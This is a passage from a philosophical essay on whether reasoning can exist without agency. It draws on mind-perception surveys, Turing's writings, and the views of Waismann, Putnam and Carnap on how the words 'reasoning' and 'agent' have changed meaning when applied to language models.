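Separating the model from the runtime has drawbacks. A model trained only on descriptions of actions may fail to recover when one of its own goes wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰). A system that learns from the results of its actions can learn to recover. The model and the runtime must also exchange everything as text or code, so small changes to the format can change how well the system works.

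Zhai and colleagues provide some evidence that acting helps. Using the same 200 questions, they trained one copy of their model to imitate expert searches and rewarded another for its own successful searches. On questions where one search depended on another, the imitator solved 73 and the rewarded copy solved 81. The rewarded copy solved nine questions that the imitator missed, and the imitator solved one that the rewarded copy missed, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. This is better evidence than the comparison with the untrained model, but the researchers constructed the expert searches from notes on the right sources, so they may not have been very good examples.

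Another argument is that even a model that only predicts depends on agents, because it learns from text that records what people tried, what failed and how they corrected it. In the paper's words, "human traces are already the products of control." If nobody had ever acted, there would be no such text, and probably no reasoning for the model to learn. But this shows only that agents had to exist first, since, as with the umbrella experiment, whoever draws the conclusion needn't be the one who acted.

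*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats the cut as a design choice and doesn't claim that reasoning and action have to go together. Engineers can keep control with people (as in Scientist AI), divide it between the model and the runtime, or build more of it into the model. The paper predicts a drift towards the last option as companies train models on the results of their own actions. If that happens, it may be because such systems are more useful, which wouldn't show that the others can't reason.

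The paper leaves open whether systems that keep control outside the model will reach a limit that more integrated ones won't. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of system the same amount of training and comparing them on new problems. It would be harder to find out whether a model has a goal while answering a single question. Pass@k can't settle this, since a system that steers towards the truth and one that merely tends to reach it could get the same score. Researchers could put an obstacle in the model's way, such as a false step inserted into its solution, and see whether it gets back to the right answer. But a theorem prover that rechecked its steps might do that too, so researchers would still have to decide whether correcting mistakes is enough for having a goal.

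## How people use the words, and how their meanings have changed

If the everyday concept of reasoning includes agency, people should hesitate to say that something reasons unless they also think it has goals, intentions or control. Several surveys provide evidence about this, although most of the researchers were studying other questions.

### How people group mental abilities

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked people to compare the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In most of the surveys, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities. For example, a respondent might judge whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain. People completed 2,399 surveys in total.

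Gray and colleagues used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear and joy, formed a group they named Experience. The other group, which they named Agency, consisted of self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. When the researchers asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated strongly with Agency (0.82) but only weakly with Experience (0.22).

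This grouping doesn't show that people regard thinking as part of agency. The researchers chose the name "Agency" themselves, and "reasoning" wasn't one of the 18 capacities. The groups also depend on which characters people compare. An adult has plenty of both thought and self-control, and a frog has little of either, so the two capacities would be grouped together even if people considered them quite different.

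*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) made a similar criticism and tried another method. The researchers had each person rate many capacities of a single character, to see which capacities went together when people disagreed about it. In the first study, 405 US adults rated either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities. The other three studies repeated this with another 406 people, had 200 people rate both the beetle and the robot, and had 431 people each rate one of 21 things, from an adult human to a stapler. In all four studies, the capacities fell into three groups instead of two. The researchers called these groups body, heart and mind.

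The 40 capacities included "reasoning about things" and five abilities that Weisman and colleagues had classed in advance as agentic. The table shows how strongly each of these belonged to each group in the first study, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If you multiply reasoning's number for each group by another ability's number for the same group, then add the three results, you get the correlation that the groups imply between reasoning and that ability.

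| Capacity | Body | Heart | Mind | Implied correlation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about things | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.56 | |
| Exercising self-restraint | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Working toward a goal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Making choices | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Having intentions | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Having free will | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

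People who thought that a beetle or robot could reason also tended to think that it could work toward a goal, which is close to minimal agency. The connection with intentions was weaker, and with free will weaker still. This is some evidence that people associate reasoning more with minimal agency than with the more demanding kinds. But people may not use these words as philosophers do. Weisman and colleagues suspect that many people take "free will" to mean moving without being made to, which a beetle can do.

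*Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* describes later studies in which US adults judged the minds of infants and children of different ages. In these studies, cognitive and agentic capacities fell into one group, which the researchers called "cognition and control". This grouping is less informative about the concepts, since children get better at both as they grow up.

### What people attribute to chatbots

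Language models make a better test, because people can easily think that they have some mental abilities and lack others. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, surveyed US adults who had no special knowledge of computing. In November 2024, 470 people rated how far language models have each of 40 capacities, from 1 to 7. In August 2025, another 604 people rated ten of these. The average ratings for the ten were:

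| Capacities | November 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about things, doing computations, knowing things, remembering things, having intelligence | 5.58 | 5.22 |
| Having intentions, having free will, having thoughts, holding beliefs, being self-aware | 2.14 | 2.19 |

People gave high ratings to a group of abilities that includes reasoning and low ratings to a group that includes intentions. This suggests that many people are willing to separate reasoning from intentional agency. But these ratings are averages for whole groups, and "doing computations" probably raised the first average, so the rating for reasoning alone may have been lower. The second group also includes having thoughts and holding beliefs. If people think that a language model reasons without thoughts or beliefs, they may mean less by "reasoning" than they would when talking about a person.

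The ratings were also easy to change. Before answering, some participants watched a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first study, people who had watched the companion video gave cognitive abilities an average of 5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. In the second study, Chen and colleagues had some people answer factual questions with a chatbot that sometimes contradicted itself. Among those who had seen the companion video, people who had already used the chatbot gave cognitive abilities 5.41, compared with 5.83 for people who hadn't. The video and the chatbot presumably changed what people believed about language models, not what they meant by "reasoning", so the ratings measure beliefs as well as concepts.

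Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about responsible agency in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. They asked about eight capacities, including intelligence, free will, and "motivation and action", but not reasoning. They also asked how people should treat an AI system that had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel. A strong majority of both groups agreed that such a system should be held accountable for its actions.

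Boghossian excludes machines from reasoning because we don't hold them responsible, but Dreksler and colleagues' respondents could at least imagine doing so. It is less clear that they were thinking about when blame is fair. On average, both groups of respondents opposed letting the same system act free of others' control. If responsibility requires control over what you do, it is odd to want a system to be responsible without having that control. The respondents may simply have been choosing whatever sounded safest.

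### What researchers think

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers, mostly academics in fields such as language technology, machine learning and neuroscience. It asked them which criteria were relevant to their use of the word "intelligence", and which they thought current language models lacked. It defined reasoning as logical inference, planning as organising actions by a deliberate strategy, and goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives.

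| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |

Many more researchers said that reasoning was lacking than said that goal achievement was. This doesn't really conflict with the survey of the public, though it looks like the reverse, because a system can achieve a goal that someone else set without having any intentions, as a thermostat does.

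A researcher who didn't mark an ability as lacking didn't necessarily think it was present. 47% didn't mark embodiment as lacking, although ChatGPT has no body. The answers date from November 2024 to January 2025, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think of current systems. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that "reasoning" has no clear definition and deserves its own survey.

The researchers also chose which of several things they would call intelligent. Slightly fewer chose autonomous agents built from language models than chose ordinary chatbots. If they had thought agency was an important part of intelligence, more of them would probably have chosen the agents.

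### Why a survey cannot settle a definition

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered answering the question "Can machines think?" by finding out how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think". He thought this would mean settling the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He proposed replacing the question with his imitation game.

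People's answers to survey questions depend on what they believe about the facts as well as on what they mean by the words. Two people may both say that a language model doesn't reason, one because they think reasoning requires intentions and the other because they think the model copies its answers from the internet. Only the first person's answer is evidence about the concept. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing a case fully, for example by telling people that a program works out new conclusions from its premises and has no goals, then asking whether it reasons. None of the surveys above did this.

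Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about the word. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, quotes the author John Thompson, who objects to the claim that models do better when they have more time to think. He says that a model is only looping until a condition is met, and adds, "This is goal-seeking, not thinking." But the core of Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning is going through a series of steps until a condition is met. Thompson and Nwadike could therefore agree about exactly what a program does and still give opposite answers in a survey. Thompson says that the model seeks a goal but doesn't think, so he separates the two words in the opposite direction from Chen's participants.

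A survey also can't determine which concept to use for a particular purpose. If 90% of people applied "reasoning" to theorem provers, we could still use Boghossian's notion to explain why we criticise people for jumping to conclusions, and Levy would still want to know whether theorem provers belong to the same natural kind as people who reason. That result would undermine only the claim that the everyday word excludes theorem provers.

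Finally, any survey describes how people use words only at the time it is taken, and the meanings of both "reasoning" and "agent" have changed a good deal in the last few years.

### When computers were people

For more than three hundred years, "computer" meant a person who did calculations. Observatories, and later aircraft laboratories, employed rooms full of computers, many of them women, to work through figures by hand.

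Turing still used the word in this sense in 1936, in the paper that introduced his mathematical idea of a computing machine. He imagined a person calculating on squared paper. What the person writes next depends on the symbols in view and on the person's state of mind. Turing pointed out that the person could stop at any point, leave a note explaining how to continue, and return after forgetting the work, so the note could replace the state of mind. The remaining process consisted only of symbols, instructions and steps from one stage to the next, and it did not require anyone to want the answer.

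Computation is a precedent for defining reasoning separately from agency. People once did the calculating, and Turing's description of it began with a person. Mathematicians can now define computation without mentioning anyone who computes, and few people would say that a laptop only imitates addition. But this doesn't show that reasoning can be separated from agency in the same way. Turing noted in 1950 that a human computer had no authority to depart from fixed rules, whereas reasoning often requires choosing which rule to use, or deciding whether to give up a premise instead of accepting a conclusion.

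Turing also predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He was about half right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that people who use language models often speak freely of what "the system wants", and chatbots display the word "thinking" while their users wait. But anyone who says in a serious discussion that machines think should still expect to be contradicted, as Thompson's remarks show.

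Even if everyone stopped objecting to the statement that machines think, it wouldn't follow that they do. Turing predicted that both words and opinions would change, but people can change their words without changing their opinions, just as astronomers say the sun rises without believing it goes round the Earth.

### How "reasoning" came to describe a kind of text

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, by Bertram Højer, traces how researchers came to use the word "reasoning" for language models. At first, the usual word was "learner". In 2019 the developers of GPT-2 called it a multitask learner because it could do many language tasks without special training for each one. In 2020 the developers of GPT-3 called it a few-shot learner because it could pick up a task from a few examples.

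Jason Wei and colleagues then found that models solved more problems if the examples in the prompt included written steps as well as answers. They said these chains of thought "elicit" reasoning. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by asking models to think step by step, and called the models "zero-shot reasoners". Companies later trained models on many such chains and used rewards to encourage longer ones. They now sell "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

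Højer concludes that "reasoning" has become "a function of the format of the model output" and no longer refers to a logical process. He cites a study in which chains of thought improved performance on some tasks even though their content was invalid. If invalid chains of thought can help, then better performance doesn't show that the model is following the argument it has written.

This is a fair description of some current usage. People in the industry count "reasoning tokens", for example, which measures how much text a model wrote but not how it reached its answer. But the description is a little unfair to the earlier researchers. Saying that written steps elicit reasoning means that the steps bring about a process, not that they are the process. Using the word for text isn't entirely new either. When a mathematics teacher asks students to show their reasoning, they hand in a page of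 writing. The teacher wants the page as evidence of what the student did, and would give no credit for a copied one. The new development is that people call a system a reasoner because it produces such writing.

### How "agent" came to describe software

"Agent" comes from the Latin verb for doing. English speakers have long used it for someone who acts, someone who acts on another person's behalf (such as an estate agent), or something that produces an effect (such as a bleaching agent). Philosophers of action mostly use it for someone who acts intentionally.

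*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) divides this philosophical sense into three levels. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and a rational agent can assess them rationally as well. Reasoning has an explicit role only at the highest level, which is similar to Pettit's view that agents reason in order to become more rational. An intentional agent might also need to reason to get from its beliefs and desires to an intention, but the definition doesn't include this.

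Computer scientists adopted a much broader sense of "agent". In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Their simplest agents only match each situation to a response, so they need no intentions and little reasoning. In the same year, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one. An agent in the weak sense works without direct human control, communicates, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The strong notion adds concepts that people usually apply to humans, such as belief and intention.

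Around 2023, developers began connecting language models to tools in a loop and calling the results agents. This use also draws on the sense of "agent" in "estate agent", someone who acts on another's behalf, because people want the software to do things for them, such as booking a flight. Some people now call almost any language model an agent if it can use a tool. By that definition, a chatbot that looks up the weather once and reports it would be an agent, even though it doesn't pursue anything beyond a single reply.

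*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI count even thermostats as agents. It uses a narrower notion, on which an agent deliberates using a model of the world, but allows that different fields may need different concepts of agency. Whether agents must reason therefore depends partly on the field. Deliberating with a model of the world is a kind of reasoning, so every agent in the narrower sense reasons, but a thermostat may not.

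### Three accounts of changes in meaning

When people start applying an old word to something new, they may be settling a question the word had left open, learning more about what it already referred to, or replacing one concept with another. Three twentieth-century philosophers each described one of these possibilities.

Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. He pointed out that no definition of an ordinary word foresees every possible case. Suppose something looks like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. You may know perfectly well how to use the word "cat" and still be unable to say whether this is one, because nobody has ever had to decide. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people regularly see colours on the border between pink and red, whereas they hardly ever have such doubts about "cat",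 though a strange enough case could raise them.

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the meaning of some words depends partly on what the world is like. People used the word "gold" long before they knew about atoms. On Putnam's view, they were referring to whatever had the same underlying nature as their examples. When chemists discovered that nature, they could say that some things people had called gold had never been gold. The chemists had learned more about what the word had always referred to, without changing its meaning. Putnam realised that the examples don't always share one nature. People call two different minerals jade, and discovering this didn't show that either was fake.

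In 1950 Rudolf Carnap gave four criteria for judging an explication, since a replacement for a vague concept can be better or worse but not true or false:

- **Similarity.** You can use the new concept in most of the cases where people used the old one, although close similarity isn't necessary.
- **Exactness.** The rules for using the new concept are precise.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept lets you state many general laws, or prove many theorems.
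- **Simplicity.** The new concept is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's example was "fish", an everyday word that once covered most animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because they could make many more generalizations about the remaining animals. Carnap thought that facts about whales gave zoologists a good reason to change the rules for using the word, but that the change wasn't a factual discovery. A follower of Putnam could reply that whales were never fish.

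An American trial provides some support for Carnap. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, since the law required inspection of fish oil. A naturalist testified that whales aren't fish, but the jury decided that whale oil was fish oil. The jurors may not have been confused about anatomy, because a definition of "fish" that suits zoologists may not be the best one for regulating oil.

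### A language model that proves a theorem

Suppose that a language model finds a proof that nobody knew before. Did it reason?

Waismann might say that "reasoning" has open texture, meaning that its use hadn't settled in advance whether a language model that finds a long and original proof is reasoning. Until recently, anyone who found such a proof also understood it, wanted to find it, believed the result and could answer for mistakes, so people had no need to decide which of these made it reasoning. A language model finds the proof, but it is unclear how many of the other things it does. This explains why competent speakers can know all the relevant facts and still disagree, though it doesn't help them choose. People can also appeal to open texture too quickly, since some uses of "reasoning" do settle the question. If a teacher has always used the word to mean "working out what follows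 from what", the model's case may be surprising but already settled.

On Putnam's view, people could discover whether the model reasoned. "Reasoning" would refer to whatever process occurs in the standard examples, such as a mathematician writing out a proof or an adult concluding that the streets are wet. If the same kind of process occurred in the model, then it reasoned, and it would have been correct to say so in 1950 as well. If not, it didn't reason, however natural it becomes to say that it did. This fits Levy's idea that reasoning is a natural kind.

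It is hard to say what would make a language model's process the same kind as a person's. A brain and a language model are made of different materials and work differently in detail, but they might go through similar steps when they eliminate a possibility. Chemists agree that two samples are both gold if they have gold's atomic number, but nobody has found a comparable test for reasoning. Even the standard examples may not share one process, since the mathematician works slowly and deliberately, while the person who remembers the rain concludes at once that the streets are wet. In that case, "reasoning" would be less like "gold" than like "jade", which names two different minerals, and what the model does might be a third kind of process.

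On Carnap's view, you would ask which concept is most useful. Consider Lawrence and Maasch's definition, with "system" in place of "reasoner", and Boghossian's, which requires responsibility:

| Criterion | Lawrence and Maasch | Boghossian |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | includes the model and the mathematician, but also thermostats | includes the mathematician, but excludes animals that many people say reason |
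| Exactness | states its conditions in symbols | leaves control and taking partly unexplained |
| Fruitfulness | helps to find which step went wrong, in a person or a machine | helps to explain who deserves criticism for a bad argument |
| Simplicity | needs only states and rules | needs an aim, a taking and control |

Lawrence and Maasch's definition is simpler and more exact. Which definition is more fruitful depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how the model found the proof, or why its earlier attempts failed, has little use for the concept of responsibility, but a journal editor deciding who must answer for an error needs it. Carnap expected scientists to care mainly about general laws. For that purpose, the broader concept looks more promising because it lets you compare people, animals and programs. But Lawrence and Maasch's version may be too broad to support many interesting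 laws, since few things are true of both mathematicians and thermostats. A better concept for finding such laws would probably be narrower, though it would not necessarily include agency.

The three views are partly compatible. The word's old meaning may have left the question open, a scientific discovery may show that people and models work in similar ways, and that discovery may be a good reason to adopt a broader concept. The views differ on what you should say to someone who rejects the change. If Putnam is right about "reasoning", that person may be mistaken. If Carnap is right, they are using a different concept, and you can only argue that theirs is less useful.

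### Discovery or a change of subject

When people start to use the word "reasoning" differently, they may have discovered something about reasoning or started to talk about something else. One way to tell is to check how many of the clear judgements they used to make with the word, and of the inferences they used to draw from it, they still accept. If they still accept most of both, and gave up the rest because of new evidence, they probably made a discovery. If they dropped most of them without evidence against them, they have changed the subject.

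The word "computer" shows how the test works. If you knew in 1900 that somebody was a computer, you could infer that they earned wages and sometimes got bored. You can't infer either about a laptop, because the noun's meaning has changed, not because we found out that those inferences had been wrong in 1900. The verb "compute" has hardly changed. If someone computed a square root in 1900, you could infer that they followed a procedure, that the answer was right or wrong, and that you could check it by repeating the steps. You can infer the same things when a laptop computes one. So the name of an activity can keep its meaning while the name for whoever performs it changes meaning.

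It helps to distinguish two new uses of "reasoning". Højer describes one, in which reasoning is a type of text. The other applies the word to the process by which a language model finds a proof. The table lists some things you would normally infer if a mathematician reasoned her way to a theorem.

| What you would infer | Reasoning as a type of text | A model finding a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion depended on the premises | not necessarily | probably |
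| Finding a bad step would be a reason to withdraw the conclusion | not necessarily | yes |
| Whatever reasoned was trying to find something out | no | yes, if a model in a loop with tools has goals |
| Whatever reasoned believes the conclusion | no | disputed |
| You could fairly blame it for carelessness | no | probably not |

When "reasoning" is used to mean a type of text, the word loses nearly all of its earlier meaning. This use also reverses some clear judgements. People used to say that a student who silently works out an answer is reasoning, and that a student who recites a memorised proof isn't. If reasoning is a type of text, a model that writes out memorised steps is reasoning, and a model that works out the answer internally and gives it at once is not. Nobody found evidence that the old judgements were wrong; the word is now being used for something else. Calling some models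 "reasoning models" therefore doesn't settle whether anything reasons without being an agent.

When people use "reasoning" for finding proofs, they keep the inferences that connect premises, steps and conclusions, and they keep the judgement about the student who recites. They leave belief in doubt and mostly give up blame. Whether this changes the subject depends on how important the links to belief and blame were, and one way to find out is to see whether people already did without them in familiar cases. They did at least do without blame, since people say that a toddler worked out who was at the door but don't think she would have been at fault if she had got it wrong. Giving up blame is therefore a small change to the everyday concept, although it does depart from Boghossian's. Familiar cases of reasoning without belief are harder to find. The nearest are cases where people reason from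 something they only suppose, but those people have plenty of other beliefs.

The meaning of "agent" has changed more than that of "reasoning". Calling a person an agent in the philosopher's sense implied that they had goals, kept pursuing them when something went wrong, had intentions and reasons, and could usually be praised or blamed. The implications about goals and persistence still hold for a language model that works on a task for hours, using tools and correcting its mistakes, but people disagree about whether it has intentions. They mostly blame someone else for what it does. If it deletes your files, you complain to the company that made it or to the colleague who gave it access.

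This part of the change in how people use "agent" is close to a move from intentional and responsible agency to minimal agency. The word's meaning has changed, but nobody has discovered that intentions were never part of what philosophers meant by it. The looser use, for any model that can call a tool, doesn't require even goals or persistence, so it refers to something else entirely.

People who have adopted the newer use can still mistakenly draw inferences that fit only the older one. Someone might argue that agents are responsible for what they do, that this program is an agent, and that the program is therefore responsible for the deleted files. The first premise is plausible about people who act intentionally, and the second is true of software that uses tools, but no single sense of "agent" clearly makes both true. People can make the same mistake with both words at once. If a company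 sells a "reasoning agent", you can infer that the product writes intermediate text and uses tools, but not that its reasoning depends on its agency, or that it has either in the sense philosophers dispute.
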